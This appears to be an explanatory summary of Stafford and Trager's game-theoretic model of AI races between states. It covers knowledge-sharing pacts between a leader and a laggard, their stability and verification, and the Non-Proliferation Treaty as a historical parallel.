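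Higher stakes can make the pact easier to sustain. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing from 4 per period to 1, the leader prefers to race at every gap. They find, partly by computation, that when discoveries are frequent, each has a low chance of being transformative, stakes are high and α is moderate, the pact works only at middling gaps. If α is low enough, a wide gap is always sufficient, because either the laggard drops out or the leader shares knowledge to prevent the laggard's accidents.

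The leader might pay the laggard to stay out, as in the tax game with unequal developers. Without a court to enforce the deal, this can fail. If the leader makes a single large payment, the laggard could take it and race anyway. If the leader pays regularly, the gap widens as the leader advances, until the laggard is no longer a threat and the payments stop. The laggard foresees this and breaks the deal shortly before that point. The leader foresees that too, so the deal unravels. Sharing knowledge instead keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can always go back to racing. Cash works in some cases where sharing knowledge does not, particularly when discoveries are rare.

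No outside body has to enforce the pact. Each state's threat to race removes the other's temptation, provided the gap is right. The states do need some idea of whether the other is complying, but Stafford and Trager find that the pact can survive if one of them sees very little:

- If the laggard can do research in secret, it cannot use what it finds without revealing itself, and an accident would expose it. When transformative AI is far off or accidents are costly, secret research isn't worthwhile.
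- If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can hand over one on a fixed schedule. A leader that has a run of bad luck may then have nothing to share, and the pact collapses although nobody cheated.

The pact restrains only the laggard, while the leader continues towards transformative AI. The model does not include the leader's spending on safety, so ending the race allows the leader to take more care but does not require it.

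Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968. The first American and Soviet drafts banned only the spread of nuclear weapons. States without nuclear weapons objected, including several that American intelligence had judged able to build a bomb within a decade, and the final text promised them civilian nuclear technology. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could develop them.

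The treaty fits the idea that a laggard gets a deal when it is close enough to be a threat. But alliances and security guarantees also held states back from building nuclear weapons, and one historian cited in the draft denies that the United States saw the treaty as such a bargain. Some studies have also found that states that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons. In the model, sharing discoveries never narrows the gap, but a real leader may struggle to find discoveries that would be valuable to the laggard without helping it catch up.
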